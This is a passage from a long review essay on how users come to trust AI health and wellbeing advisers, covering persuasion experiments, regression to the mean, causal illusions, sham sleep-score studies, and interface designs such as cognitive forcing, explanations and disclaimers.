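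The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers. The 263 people who received advice were American adults recruited online, and all of them got feedback. In the first conversation, GPT-5 changed the minds of 83% of the people it disagreed with, while human advisers changed the minds of 50%. After four right answers in a row, GPT-5's success rate was 90%, which was not a significant increase, and the human advisers' was 51%.

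That comparison was biased against finding a benefit from early successes, because GPT-5 had argued for the truth in most of the first conversations but only half of the last ones, and people are harder to talk into a falsehood when they are confident of the right answer. In a fairer comparison, GPT-5's success rate rose from 74% to 90% after four right answers. This increase was only just statistically significant, and it was not significant under another reasonable calculation. When two of the first four answers were wrong, the success rate fell from 74% to 55%, a slightly larger change than the rise after four right answers.

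### How high initial trust arises

Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in chatbots and then lose it. This fits most of their data, but the experiments can't show where the initial trust came from. Of the participants who talked to GPT-5, 94% correctly judged that it was an AI. Many had probably used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot before, so they may have already learned to trust chatbots from earlier successes. The same could be true in the UK AI Security Institute's trial, where three quarters of people said they had followed advice from a single conversation.

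The experiments also made participants easy to persuade. Participants earned nothing for correct answers, and the questions had no bearing on their lives. All five conversations took place in one sitting, and the chatbot had instructions to be as persuasive as possible. People asking about their own symptoms have more reason to be careful, but they seldom learn the correct answer a minute later.

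Students who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability did better on the initial questions but were no harder to persuade. Students who enjoy effortful thinking were slightly harder to persuade.

Students also learned little from feedback about why the chatbot was wrong. In the first experiment, students who had talked to the always-wrong chatbot rated honest mistakes (5.7 out of 7) and instructions to mislead them (5.9) as about equally likely explanations. Similarly, a user who discovers that a recommended supplement doesn't work can't tell from this whether the software made a mistake or the seller paid for the recommendation.

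### Five days with the same adviser

Repeated use can also raise trust when users get no clear evidence of success. In September 2026, Google DeepMind published *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues), a study of 992 people who talked with a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three versions of the chatbot. One had no information about the user, another received summaries of the earlier conversations, and the third received a profile based on a long questionnaire.

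Ratings of the non-personalised chatbot's competence and usefulness each rose by about 0.14 points a day, or just over half a point in total. People's willingness to take its advice rose by about a third of a point. Ratings of competence and usefulness rose at similar rates for the personalised versions.

Relationship advice has no agreed correct answers, so these increases can't have come from seeing the chatbot proved right, as in a quiz. Some participants may have tried its advice at home and liked the result, while others may have become used to it. The study can't separate these explanations because every group used a chatbot. It also excluded the roughly one in ten participants who dropped out before finishing all five sessions. If they left because they were unimpressed, the remaining participants' ratings overstate users' opinion of the chatbot.

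Memory had little effect. People whose chatbot remembered them did not feel closer to it or think it more competent than other participants did. On the first day, when the memory version had nothing to remember yet, both personalised versions made people less willing to take advice. Akbulut and colleagues think this may be because these versions had extra instructions on how to personalise their replies.

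After the last session, participants used the chatbot to help them find alternative uses for a household item. Some of its suggestions were impossible, and participants believed that part of their bonus depended on giving plausible answers. Those with the memory version accepted no more impossible suggestions than those with the unpersonalised version. They may have accepted slightly more plausible ones, about half a suggestion more per person. If that difference is real, they were better calibrated.

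This is mildly reassuring about memory, but it doesn't show that repeated use is harmless. Participants didn't do the task before the five days, so the study can't show whether they had become more likely to accept bad suggestions. Most people are also far better at judging what a household item can do than at judging health advice.

By the end of the study, participants were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking friends or experts. Those who used the unpersonalised or memory version had become less comfortable asking other people. If something similar happened with health advice, growing trust in a chatbot could make users less likely to consult the people who might notice its mistakes.

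### When the mistakes come first

An adviser's mistakes may matter more if they come early. Nourani and colleagues tested this by showing people 40 pictures of insects and spiders, each with a label that supposedly came from an AI system. Only 19 labels were correct. Half of the 111 participants whose data they analysed saw all the correct labels first, and half saw all the wrong ones first. About half had studied entomology for at least a year at university, and the rest knew little or nothing about insects.

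The order made no significant difference for the novices. They trusted the system throughout and greatly overestimated its accuracy, presumably because they couldn't recognise most of the errors.

The order in which the experts saw correct and incorrect labels strongly affected their trust. Those who saw correct labels first began with high trust and lowered it when the errors started. Those who saw errors first began with low trust, and it barely recovered even though every later label was correct. One expert noticed the improvement but wrote that the earlier mistakes had been "too scandalous".

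This partly supports the idea that early successes build trust. A good start made experts more willing to trust the system, but they still noticed later errors. The loss of trust after a bad start lasted longer, which could lead an expert to reject a system that had since improved. However, the test was extreme, because real systems rarely make all their mistakes in one block.

Healthcare professionals also seem able to spot some errors without being told. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mostly of nurses, participants rated incorrect AI recommendations as much less trustworthy than correct ones before they saw any feedback. Over 21 cases, trust declined in one series and stayed fairly stable in the other. So trust doesn't always fall steadily when an adviser makes mistakes, and how it changes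 may depend on which cases people see and how convincing the errors are.

People can also overreact when they see an algorithm make a mistake, avoiding it even when it would still do better than the alternative. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named this *algorithm aversion* in a 2015 paper, which found that people who had seen an algorithm err tended to prefer a human. For example, a runner might abandon a good training app after one bad suggestion, then follow worse advice from a friend.

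In Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment, GPT-5 lost more influence through its errors than the human advisers did, as algorithm aversion would predict. But after getting half its answers wrong, it still changed people's minds 55% of the time, compared with 45% for equally unreliable humans. The comparison is imperfect because the human advisers often argued badly, and about half of the people they advised thought they were talking to an AI.

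A bad experience with one health product can also make a user wary of others. In *A novel framework for operationalising patient and public involvement*, one of seven people consulted about a planned exercise tool had received inconsistent guidance from different coaches in the Zoe health app. Some of it was wrong and had made their symptoms worse. This left them wary of digital advice in general, though the coaches may well have been human.

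### What users say won or lost their trust

Interviews can follow trust over months of ordinary use, which the experiments couldn't. The older people in Meng and colleagues' study kept looking for evidence that their devices worked, but much of what they found was weak. Some took busy charts and fast updates as signs that a device was analysing a lot. One had suspected that an earlier device, which displayed only a heart rate, showed made-up data. Delays and lost connections also made them doubt the measurements, though a device with a poor Bluetooth connection can still measure a pulse well.

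Users' best test of a reading was how their own body felt. One person believed a bad sleep score only when they also felt tired. Another trusted a high heart rate after exercise, when they could feel their heart pounding, but found high readings "a bit exaggerated" when they felt nothing. This test is sensible up to a point, but it leads users to doubt a device most when it reports something they can't feel, which is also when it could tell them something new.

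Students' trust in a chatbot coach seemed to depend most on whether it remembered them. Shah, Lalwani and Salam (2026), in *GROW*, gave 30 undergraduates in Abu Dhabi a wellbeing coach for a week. In written answers, students said they trusted it more when it followed up on earlier conversations, for example by asking how they were coping with midterm exams. They lost trust when it repeated itself, and called such replies "robotic" or "shallow". One student complained that it always agreed with them.

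The students' accounts seem to conflict with Google DeepMind's study, where memory didn't improve people's ratings of the chatbot. The students may have been describing what they liked about a coach they were coming to trust anyway. Memory may also matter more for a coach, which follows up on goals, than for a chatbot that discusses a new relationship topic each day. A coach's ability to remember a student's exams is not evidence that it gives good advice about them.

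In *The Labor of Storytelling*, Goel, Mott and colleagues (2026) heard more careful accounts from 21 chronically ill Americans about using AI to explain their illness to doctors, employers and others. Many had built up trust over repeated use by checking sources, comparing models and noting whether earlier answers had been accurate. Some came to see the AI as a mentor or a doctor who listens, while others still treated it as just a tool. Trust could also break suddenly, as when one man objected strongly to a draft for his workplace that mentioned his medication.

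Goel and colleagues also noticed that people often did most of their checking early on and then settled into a fixed view of the system. This is a reasonable way to save effort if the product stays the same, but companies keep updating their models, so a user may keep trusting a system because an older version passed their checks.

### Who is won over by early successes

Some people are cautious about AI health advice, including most of those in KFF's poll who hadn't recently used it. Experiments that give every participant an adviser can't show whether cautious people would come to trust one in ordinary life, because many of them would never ask it for advice. Caution may affect who uses these products more than how people behave once they start.

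Among people who use an AI adviser, early successes seem to affect trust mainly when users can tell that the advice was right. Jones and colleagues' participants could tell because the researchers showed them the answers, and the entomologists could because they knew their insects. An experienced runner who knows how a hard week feels may also be able to judge a training app's advice. The runner would probably become more willing to follow the app after a few sensible suggestions and more careful after a few bad ones.

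A person asking a chatbot about an unfamiliar symptom is more like the novices looking at insects. They may trust the chatbot from the start because it is fluent, well known or recommended by a doctor, and grow more comfortable with it over time. But if they can't tell good answers from bad ones, the accuracy of its early answers can't raise or lower their trust.

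## Why an early success says little about a health adviser

People who can't judge a suggestion on its merits can still follow it and see how they feel. Nautilus' *The Pitfalls of AI Health Coaches* describes an invented user who feels worn down and is thinking of seeing a doctor. An AI coach suggests fasting for 12 hours a day instead of 18. The user tries it, has more energy and decides not to see a doctor, whose tests could have revealed an underactive thyroid.

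If a user has more energy after following a suggestion, the suggestion may have had nothing to do with it. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, a good record made people trust a chatbot more, but the researchers had supplied the correct answers, which a user who feels better after taking health advice doesn't have. A useless suggestion can seem to work because of regression to the mean, natural recovery, the user's expectations, or a score that comes from the same system as the advice.

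### Better nights after bad ones

Suppose a user's sleep score averages 75 with a standard deviation of 8, so about two nights in three fall between 67 and 83. Suppose also that the correlation between one night's score and the next is 0.4, where 0 would mean that one night's score doesn't help predict the next. One morning the score is 59, and the user asks a coach for help.

That score is 16 points below average. With a correlation of 0.4, the user should expect only 0.4 of the gap to remain the next night:

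75 + 0.4 × (59 − 75) = 75 − 6.4 = 68.6

The expected gain is nearly 10 points without any help. If the scores follow a bell curve, the next night's score has about a 90% chance of beating 59. If the gap keeps shrinking at the same rate, the expected score for the night after that is about 72. The user sees scores of roughly 59, 69 and 72 and credits the coach for the improvement.

A very low score is usually partly due to bad luck, such as a noisy street or a sensor error. The same bad luck seldom recurs in full the next night, so the score tends to rise even if the user's health hasn't changed. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*. The effect is largest for people who seek help when they are at their worst, as many do.

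Adaptive software can strengthen the illusion by targeting those moments. If a rule sends a message after every unusually short night, the next night will usually be longer. Praise, by contrast, would seem to do harm, because on the same figures a user congratulated on a 91 should expect about 81 the next night.

*Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention for Stabilizing Sleep Hours of Japanese Workers* reports that one group slept longer after messages telling them they had slept too little, but that their sleep didn't change after other messages. Regression to the mean alone could produce that pattern. Because the trial was micro-randomised, like HeartSteps, researchers can compare short nights followed by a message with short nights followed by none. A user can't make that comparison if the app sends a message after every short night.

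### Recovery that was coming anyway

Natural recovery is a real improvement in health that the advice didn't cause. Someone who asks a chatbot about a cold on the third day and drinks the ginger tea it suggests would probably feel better within a week anyway. *Bridging the divide between causal illusions in the laboratory* notes that belief in alternative remedies is strongest for conditions that often clear up by themselves. Regular users of echinacea, for example, may keep taking it for colds despite evidence from many sources that it doesn't work.

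In *Illusions of causality*, Matute, Blanco and colleagues (2015) review 20 years of their own experiments on how such beliefs form. Participants typically imagine that they are doctors and read 40 or 50 patient records, one at a time. Each record shows whether the patient took a drug and whether they recovered. The drug does nothing. For example, the recovery rate might be 80% both with and without it. Participants then rate the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100, and often rate it well above 0.

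The correct way to judge the drug is to compare the two recovery rates:

Δ*p* = P(recovery with the drug) − P(recovery without it)

The same sum works for a sleep tip. Here is an illustrative month for a user who followed a tip on 25 nights out of 30:

| | Woke rested | Woke tired |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the tip | 20 | 5 |
| Ignored the tip | 4 | 1 |

The user woke rested at the same rate with and without the tip (Δ*p* = 20/25 − 4/5 = 0), so these records show no sign that it helped. But the user can remember 20 mornings when they followed it and woke rested. Matute and colleagues report that people give extra weight to such coincidences and too little to the other three boxes.

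Frequent recovery strengthens the illusion that a treatment works. People believe more in a worthless drug when 75% of patients recover than when 25% do. Frequent use also strengthens the illusion, which is strongest when both use and recovery are common. Matute and colleagues give the example of back pain, which often goes away by itself and for which alternative practitioners provide 40% of primary care in the United States.

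Belief and use also reinforce each other. In one experiment, participants decided which patients should get a worthless drug. Those whose patients had no side effects gave it more often, so they saw fewer people recover without it and came to believe in it more. *The Lack of Side Effects of an Ineffective Treatment* reports that people tend to use a treatment more than half the time even without encouragement. Most wellbeing suggestions cost little, seldom hurt and arrive daily. A user who follows all of them never finds out what would have happened without them.

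People can be misled about a remedy without taking it themselves. When some participants gave patients the drug and others only watched the same sequence of patients, both groups formed similar illusions that it worked. A user could therefore come to believe in an app because of a friend's results or testimonials that leave out everyone who got better without it.

These experiments use imaginary patients, and the rating scale starts at zero, so careless answers alone would raise the average. But carelessness doesn't explain why ratings rise when recovery is more frequent. More practice may not fix the problem. In a computer simulation that Matute and colleagues describe, the false association fades after enough cases, but *Persistence of Causal Illusions After Extensive Training* reports that people's illusions can survive long training.

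### Feeling better because a number was good

Expectations can also change how people feel, and perhaps how they perform. In *Placebo Sleep Affects Cognitive Functioning*, Draganich and Erdal (2014) attached sensors to 50 students and pretended to calculate how much of the night they had spent in REM sleep, the stage associated with vivid dreams. They told each student, at random, that the figure was either 16.2%, supposedly below average, or 28.7%, supposedly above. The students then took a stressful arithmetic test in which they heard a number every 1.6 seconds and added it to the previous one. Students told the lower figure averaged 22 correct answers out of 50, and those told the higher figure averaged 35. How well students thought they had slept made no difference to their scores.

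The experimenter knew which result each student had received, which could have influenced the scores. In a second experiment, with 56 students in the two false-feedback groups, someone unaware of the hypotheses gave the tests. The gap between the groups fell from about 13 answers to 6. Students given good news also did better on a word-finding test, but two other tests showed no significant effect. The paper compares the students' scores with published norms, not with the scores of students who got no feedback, so it is hard to tell whether good news raised scores or bad news lowered them.

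Later evidence on performance is thin and mixed. *Manipulating sleep duration perception changes cognitive performance* (2020) used fast and slow clocks to mislead people about how long they had been able to sleep, and found an effect on performance, but it was an exploratory study of 16 people. In three studies of young adults, *The relationship between subjective sleep quality and cognitive performance* found no link between how well people thought they had slept and how well they did on tests such as working memory. If believing you had slept badly were enough to impair thinking, some link should have appeared. A machine's sleep rating, given just before a test, might affect people more than their own impressions do, but it would take a larger experiment to establish that.

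There is better evidence that false scores change how people with insomnia feel. Gavriloff, Sheaves and colleagues (2018), in *Sham sleep feedback delivered via actigraphy biases daytime symptom reports*, gave 63 of them a watch that showed a false result when they got up. By evening, those shown a bad result felt 0.79 standard deviations less alert and 0.55 more tired than those shown a good one. In a test of sustained attention, the difference was only 0.12 and could easily have been chance. Semler and Harvey (2005), in *Misperception of Sleep can Adversely Affect Daytime Functioning in Insomnia*, had earlier given 22 people with insomnia good or bad news about their sleep on three mornings. Their measured sleep didn't differ between good-news and bad-news mornings, so any change in their day is easier to attribute to the news.

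Healthy sleepers may be less affected. In *Poor false sleep feedback does not affect pre-sleep cognitive arousal*, Robson, Ellis and Elder (2022) emailed 54 of them a false sleep score of either 92 or 22 out of 100, with a happy or unhappy face. The two groups didn't differ in how much their minds raced at bedtime, or in the sleep they recorded in their diaries over the next week. The study measured sleep rather than how people felt or performed during the day, so it wasn't a failed replication of the earlier studies. It was also small, and each person saw only one score, whereas a watch gives a new one every morning.

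In a four-week study, *Effects of Wearable Fitness Trackers and Activity Adequacy Mindsets*, Zahrt, Evans and colleagues (2023) gave 162 adults an Apple Watch and secretly cut some people's displayed step counts by 40%. Compared with people who saw accurate counts, these participants ate less healthily, their mental health and self-esteem got worse, and their blood pressure and resting heart rate rose, although the number of steps they took didn't change. Raising the displayed count by 40% made little difference. The researchers measured many outcomes and called the results preliminary, and the findings on blood pressure and heart rate only just reached statistical significance.

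Users react differently when a score contradicts how they feel. One person in *The Data-Expectation Gap* (2025) was happy with their sleep until they saw a poor score, and then felt they "didn't sleep that good". Others noticed the mismatch and ignored it.

The label "AI" may itself create expectations. In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do* (2023), people performed better with a sham AI system and rated it well, even after the researchers had described it negatively. The study didn't compare it with a sham system that had no AI label, so the label may not explain the whole effect.

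When a good score makes someone feel better, the improvement is real and has value. But it is poor evidence that the advice is good, because a coach with worse advice and equally encouraging scores might have the same effect.

### When the adviser also keeps the score

A higher score is weak evidence that advice worked if the same system produces both the advice and the score. A user who follows the suggestion to go to bed 40 minutes earlier, for example, may lie awake for some of that time, and a wrist device may count it as sleep. Wrist devices detect most sleep, but *Consumer Smartwatch Technology in Health and Performance Research* reports that they tend to mistake wakefulness for light sleep. The error can be large in people with insomnia, who may lie awake without moving. *Past, Present, and Future of Multisensory Wearable Technology to Monitor Sleep* cites a study of 36 people with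 severe insomnia complaints, in which a movement sensor's estimate of sleep differed from the laboratory recording by an average of 49 minutes and was generally too high.

A user could therefore go to bed 40 minutes early, lie still but awake for those 40 minutes, and get credit for 20 more minutes of sleep. The score would go up and the advice would seem to have worked, but the user would be no better rested.

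Research trials can have the same weakness. *Personalized Machine Learning Intervention to Improve Sleep Quality Using Wearable Technology* (Quezada Reyes and Trejo, 2026) describes a planned trial with 32 adults in Mexico City. Software learns which of a Samsung watch's sleep measurements best predict each participant's Samsung sleep score, then selects advice aimed at those measurements. The trial's main outcome is that same score. Because the score is a composite, the software may partly be learning Samsung's formula. A control group that receives general sleep advice accounts for regression to the mean but doesn't solve this problem. The trial also includes a standard sleep questionnaire as a secondary outcome, which provides a check that doesn't rely on the watch.

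Users of commercial products usually can't find out how much a score depends on the behaviour that the advice targets. *Heart rate variability–guided endurance training* says that companies keep most of their formulas for readiness and recovery scores secret, and that few of the scores have been independently validated. Companies may also change the formulas, as *Validation of nocturnal resting heart rate and heart rate variability* points out, so a score could improve after a software update even if the user's nights haven't changed.

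Comparing the score with how one feels doesn't reliably show whether the advice worked. In *Perception Versus Reality*, Nolasco, Vargo and colleagues (2023) found no long-term improvement in measured sleep quality among people who had worn an Oura ring for 10 to 12 months and believed their sleep habits had improved. In *AI Solutionism and Digital Self-Tracking with Wearables*, Nolasco, Vargo and Kise (2025) suggest that users may have wanted the ring to work, but accept that it may have missed real changes in their habits.

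Heart rate variability, a major component of readiness scores, also has an uncertain connection to how people feel. Ungaro, Wolfe and colleagues (2026), in *Disconnection Between Self-Reported Wellbeing and Heart Rate Variability from Wearables*, followed 39 people for three months in a study funded by PepsiCo. Average variability was almost the same whether people reported stress (63.5 milliseconds) or not (63.1). But Hannon, O'Hagan and colleagues (2025), in *Associations Between Daily Heart Rate Variability and Self-Reported Wellness*, found that higher variability went with less stress and fatigue and better sleep. The results may differ because Hannon and colleagues measured variability each morning with a chest strap, while Ungaro and colleagues used overnight wristband readings and true-or-false questions. Even when a user with a low score feels tired, they may feel that way because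 they have just seen the score.

### What three improvements are worth

How much should a few good results change a user's mind? Suppose a user thinks a coach's advice is equally likely to be useful or useless. Suppose also that users improve 70% of the time after useful advice and 60% of the time after useless advice, because people often improve anyway. These figures are illustrative too, and the calculation assumes each improvement is independent.

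Each improvement multiplies the odds that the advice is useful by 0.70/0.60, or about 1.17. Three improvements in a row raise the odds from 1 to (0.70/0.60)³, or about 1.59. The probability that the advice is useful is then 1.59/2.59, or about 61%, only slightly higher than the 50% the user started with.

Suppose a second user wrongly believes that useless advice is followed by improvement only 30% of the time. Each improvement multiplies the odds for this user by 0.70/0.30, or 2.33, so three improvements bring the odds to 12.7 and the probability to about 93%. Both users saw the same three improvements and reasoned correctly from their assumptions, but the second is far too confident because they underestimated how often people get better without useful advice.

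This mistake is easy to make because users rarely see what happens without the advice. The 60% figure is also plausible. In a trial of a sleep supplement, *Effects on Sleep Quality and Bioelectrical Parameters of Cellular Health*, 19 of 29 people on placebo (65.5%) reported better sleep, against 29 of 32 (90.6%) on the supplement. The placebo figure can include regression to the mean, natural recovery and expectation. Even with a gap that large, one person's improvement would raise a 50% chance that the supplement works to only about 58%.

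Tracking more nights helps, but slowly, because useful advice in the first example still fails 30% of the time, and each failure lowers the odds that it is useful by a quarter. Even a user who knew the right percentages would typically need about 100 nights to become 90% sure that this advice was useful, and few people will keep careful records for that long to test a bedtime reminder.

### Suggestions with quick and plain effects

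People can learn about their health from experience. According to *Instruction on the Scientific Method Provides (Some) Protection Against Illusions of Causality*, people are quite good at detecting real causes, and the consistent errors appear when there is no connection to find. Someone whose calf cramps at night can stretch it and feel the pain go. In a hypothetical case where stretching, if it works, brings relief within a minute 95% of the time and waiting does so 10% of the time, a single success raises the probability that stretching works from 50% to about 90%.

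Alcohol has a fairly clear effect on some wearable readings. In Ungaro and colleagues' study, heart rate variability averaged 54.5 milliseconds when people reported drinking and 66.2 when they didn't. Part of that gap may reflect differences between people who drink often and those who rarely do, but users can compare their own nights with and without alcohol. They would learn that drinking lowers the reading, but not how much that matters for their health.

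| Suggestion | What the user can observe | What experience can show |
|---|---|---|
| Stretch a cramping calf | Relief within a minute, on many occasions | Whether it works |
| Skip coffee after lunch | Time taken to fall asleep, with and without coffee | Whether it works, if the effect is large |
| Go to bed 40 minutes earlier | Small changes in mornings that vary anyway | Little without a long comparison |
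| Drink ginger tea for a cold | A recovery that was coming anyway | Whether it soothes, but hardly whether it speeds recovery |
| Eat less salt to prevent a stroke | Nothing for years | Almost nothing about strokes |

Users can learn most from trying a suggestion when its effect comes quickly, is large compared with their normal ups and downs, would seldom happen otherwise, and is noticeable without the app's score. They also need to compare times when they followed the suggestion with times when they didn't, which is easy with coffee but impossible with a decision to have an operation.

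Experience is a particularly bad guide to whether a chatbot's reassurance about symptoms can be trusted. Suppose its advice to stay at home is wrong 2% of the time. A user who followed it ten times would have an 82% chance of seeing no mistakes. Those ten good outcomes would feel like a solid record, but a chatbot that told everyone to stay at home might do about as well if most of its users had minor complaints.

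Success with one kind of suggestion is also weak evidence about another. A coach may be right about afternoon coffee because caffeine's effect on sleep is well known, and still give poor advice about chest pain. The models in Bean and colleagues' trial, for example, were much better at naming conditions than at choosing the right level of care.

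## Design measures that keep users judging suggestions

Users can rarely tell whether a health suggestion was good by trying it, so they usually have to spot bad ones before acting. Developers can help by building systems that ask for the user's opinion first, give reasons, state how uncertain a suggestion is, slow the user down or show a warning. Researchers have tested most of these measures, but more often on meals and exam questions than on people's own symptoms.

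### Counting good and bad decisions

Suppose an AI health coach makes 100 suggestions, of which 80 are good and 20 are bad, and a user responds like this:

| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Good suggestions | 76 | 4 |
| Bad suggestions | 15 | 5 |

*Over-reliance* is the share of bad suggestions that the user accepts, here 15 out of 20, or 75%. *Under-reliance* is the share of good suggestions that the user rejects, here 4 out of 80, or 5%. The user makes the right decision 81 times, by accepting 76 good suggestions and rejecting 5 bad ones. Accepting every suggestion would have been right 80 times, so the user's judgement added one good decision in a hundred.

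Now suppose a new design cuts over-reliance to 50%. The user rejects five more bad suggestions and is right 86 times. But the design may also make the user more suspicious of good suggestions. If under-reliance rises to 11.25%, the user rejects five more good suggestions as well, and the gain disappears. A large fall in over-reliance alone therefore doesn't show that people decide better.

Counting correct decisions also gives every mistake the same weight, although an untreated heart attack matters far more than an unnecessary early night. A design that leads to fewer correct decisions overall could still be worthwhile if it prevents the worst errors.

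### Asking for the user's opinion first

*Cognitive forcing* means designing software so that people have to think before they accept a suggestion. For example, a running app could ask how tired the runner feels before it shows a readiness score.

In the best-known test, reported in *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI offered suggestions, but on a quarter of the questions it suggested replacing something other than the main source of carbohydrates.

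Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others got one of three forcing designs: they answered before seeing the suggestion and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for it, or had to click a button to see it. The three designs did about equally well. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Suggestion and explanation | Cognitive forcing |
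|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing cut over-reliance from 64% to 48% and made people about three times as likely to be right when the AI was wrong. But they still did much worse on those questions than people who had no AI, and their overall score hardly changed. The averages imply that forcing lowered accuracy from about 72% to 67% on the questions where the AI was right, though a difference that small could be due to chance. The AI alone would have scored 75%, so people in every group would have done better by accepting all its suggestions.

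Forcing designs, such as asking users to make their own guess before they see a suggestion, don't always reduce over-reliance. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Forcing may work better for meal suggestions because most people know something about food. A user who has to guess the cause of an unfamiliar rash before seeing a chatbot's answer may have little to compare that answer with.

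### Reasons without a recommendation

People can skip an explanation if the answer is next to it, so explanations may not help them judge advice. In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, Gajos and Mamykina (2022) measured whether people learned from explanations, as a test of whether they took them in. Participants saw pairs of meals and chose the one with more fat, protein, fibre or carbohydrate. Three questions relied on each nutrition fact, such as that avocados contain a lot of fat. Participants answered the first alone, the second with help from a simulated AI, and the third alone again.

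The learning scores below are the improvement from the first question to the third, as a share of the possible improvement. They are compared with the same people's scores on facts for which they got no help and only found out whether they had answered correctly.

| Help on the second question | Learning with this help | Learning without help |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 0.21 | 0.19 |
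| Own answer first, then both | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Explanation only | 0.34 | 0.14 |

In an experiment by Gajos and Mamykina, people learned from the AI only when it gave them a fact and left the choice to them. This design also improved their answers while they had the AI's help, and a repeat of the experiment with new participants confirmed both results. Answering before seeing the AI's suggestion didn't help people learn, even though it reduces over-reliance. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that answering first makes people think harder about what they already know, but doesn't get them to combine that knowledge with what the AI tells them.

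Explanation without a recommendation is the clearest example here of a tested boost, because people could still use what they had learned after the help was removed. But the final questions came within minutes, so the experiment doesn't show whether the knowledge lasts. The AI was also always right, and people might have learned a false claim just as well, such as that avocados contain almost no fat.

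A sleep-coaching app could use this design by telling a user, "You had coffee after five o'clock on four of your five worst nights", without recommending a change. The user would have to work out what to change, and might remember the connection after cancelling the app. But leaving out the recommendation doesn't guarantee better decisions. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested advice without a direct answer, along with two other measures, on 400 people solving logic problems and estimating quantities from pictures. The measures reduced over-reliance but generally didn't make people better at telling when to rely on the advice.

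If an app gives a recommendation, its explanation should make the recommendation easy to check. *AI Watchdog* summarises five studies with 731 people, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. This may be why full explanations worked well in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, where people looked for the shortest path through a network or corrected spelling. Partial explanations, meant to make people think, also reduced over-reliance, but less than full ones did. A user can easily check a coach's claim that they slept badly after late coffee, but not a claim that their heart rate variability shows they are getting ill.

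Even when people have the information they need to check a suggestion, highlighting it may not help. In *Trust in Generative AI for Health Information Consumption*, Ahmed, Leroy and colleagues (2026) gave 338 students and then 563 online workers a hospital's discharge instructions next to a summary by GPT-4o. Some summaries contained errors in three places. People trusted the accurate summaries more, but putting key passages in bold made no significant difference. People who said they habitually depended on AI were less sensitive to the errors. Habit may weaken checking, or people who check less may come to depend on AI more.

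Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem (2026) report in *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust* that few people click on a chatbot's links to sources, although they cite research in which those who did made better decisions about when to rely on the chatbot. In their experiment, 57 people searched for health information using one of two chatbots that differed in warmth and formality. The chatbot's tone affected how often people used the source pages, so changing it might encourage them to check sources, but the study is too small to settle which tone is best.

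### Doubt and tone

A chatbot could show when its confidence in an answer is low, but users may overlook this. In Buçinca and colleagues' meal experiment, some people saw the AI's confidence as a percentage whenever it was low. They did no better than people who saw only the explanation.

Users may miss cautious wording even more easily. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, asked 115 people, mostly in Germany, Britain and Switzerland, to judge 15 short chatbot answers about chest pain, rashes, headaches, heartburn and a child's fever. Participants rated cautious answers about as confident as firm ones. A flat statement that heartburn is never dangerous scored 4.0 out of 7 for confidence. A statement that a headache with visual disturbance was "probably just eye strain or dehydration" scored 4.3, and 36% of participants thought it was accurate.

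These comparisons are rough because the answers differed in more than tone, and everyone saw them in the same order. The two researchers also judged which answers were accurate without asking a clinician. Participants may have rated the heartburn answer as less confident because they disagreed with it. Even so, the headache answer shows why adding "probably" is a weak safeguard, since the reassurance remains and users aren't told what else could be wrong.

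In *Designing Trustworthy LLM-based Wellbeing Recommendation through Controllable Interaction*, Said and Weilenmann propose that developers of wellbeing chatbots set how direct the advice is instead of leaving that to the language model. For instance, "You should go for a run today" could become a suggestion to consider a light run if the user feels up to it. The softer version expresses doubt and also gives the user something to check, namely whether they feel up to a run. The paper reports no experiment testing this, so it isn't clear whether users would check.

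A chatbot's personality, as well as its wording, can affect whether users question its advice. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) tested several versions of a chatbot with community health workers in India. In cases with no clear answer, workers followed all the wrong advice from a version that presented itself as a friend. They resisted some wrong advice from a version that spoke for the health department, but they also rejected 11.1% of its correct advice, compared with 6.2% for the friend. Many commercial coaches are also friendly, and their users have less training than these workers.

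### Disclaimers and lessons about AI

The cheapest measure is a disclaimer such as "AI can make mistakes". It may help the company in court, but there is little evidence that it makes users much more careful. In Denecke and Gabarron's study, the share of people who would seek a second opinion ranged from 50% to 89% for answers with a disclaimer and from 41% to about 88% for answers without one. The highest figure in each group was for bad advice that most participants recognised as inaccurate, so the content probably mattered more than the disclaimer.

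*The Transparency Trap* (2026) gives two reasons why disclaimers may fail. People get used to a warning that appears under every answer, much as HeartSteps users seem to have got used to walking prompts. They may also take the warning as a sign of honesty and trust the answer more.

Language models seem to give fewer explicit disclaimers than they used to. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, asked models from five companies 500 medical questions, three times each, and looked for statements that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. Such statements appeared in 26.3% of answers from the one 2022 model they tested and in 0.97% of answers from 2025 models. Across all years, the statements were rarer in answers about emergencies (4.8%) and drug safety (2.5%) than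 in answers about symptoms and treatment (14.1%).

The count left out advice to consult a doctor, so the fall doesn't mean that chatbots stopped giving it. This may help explain why other studies cited by Denecke and Gabarron found disclaimers in 70% to 100% of answers. The tests also ended in April 2025 and used the companies' developer interfaces. Consumer apps such as ChatGPT and Gemini keep a warning on the screen, whatever the answer contains.

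Longer warnings have more effect, at least on attitudes. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, November 2026) reports an experiment with 500 American adults. One group saw only the standard one-line warning. The others first read a series of cards, each with a risk, an example of a bad health answer and the reason it was bad. Everyone then looked at the same five health conversations, with answers by GPT-5.2.

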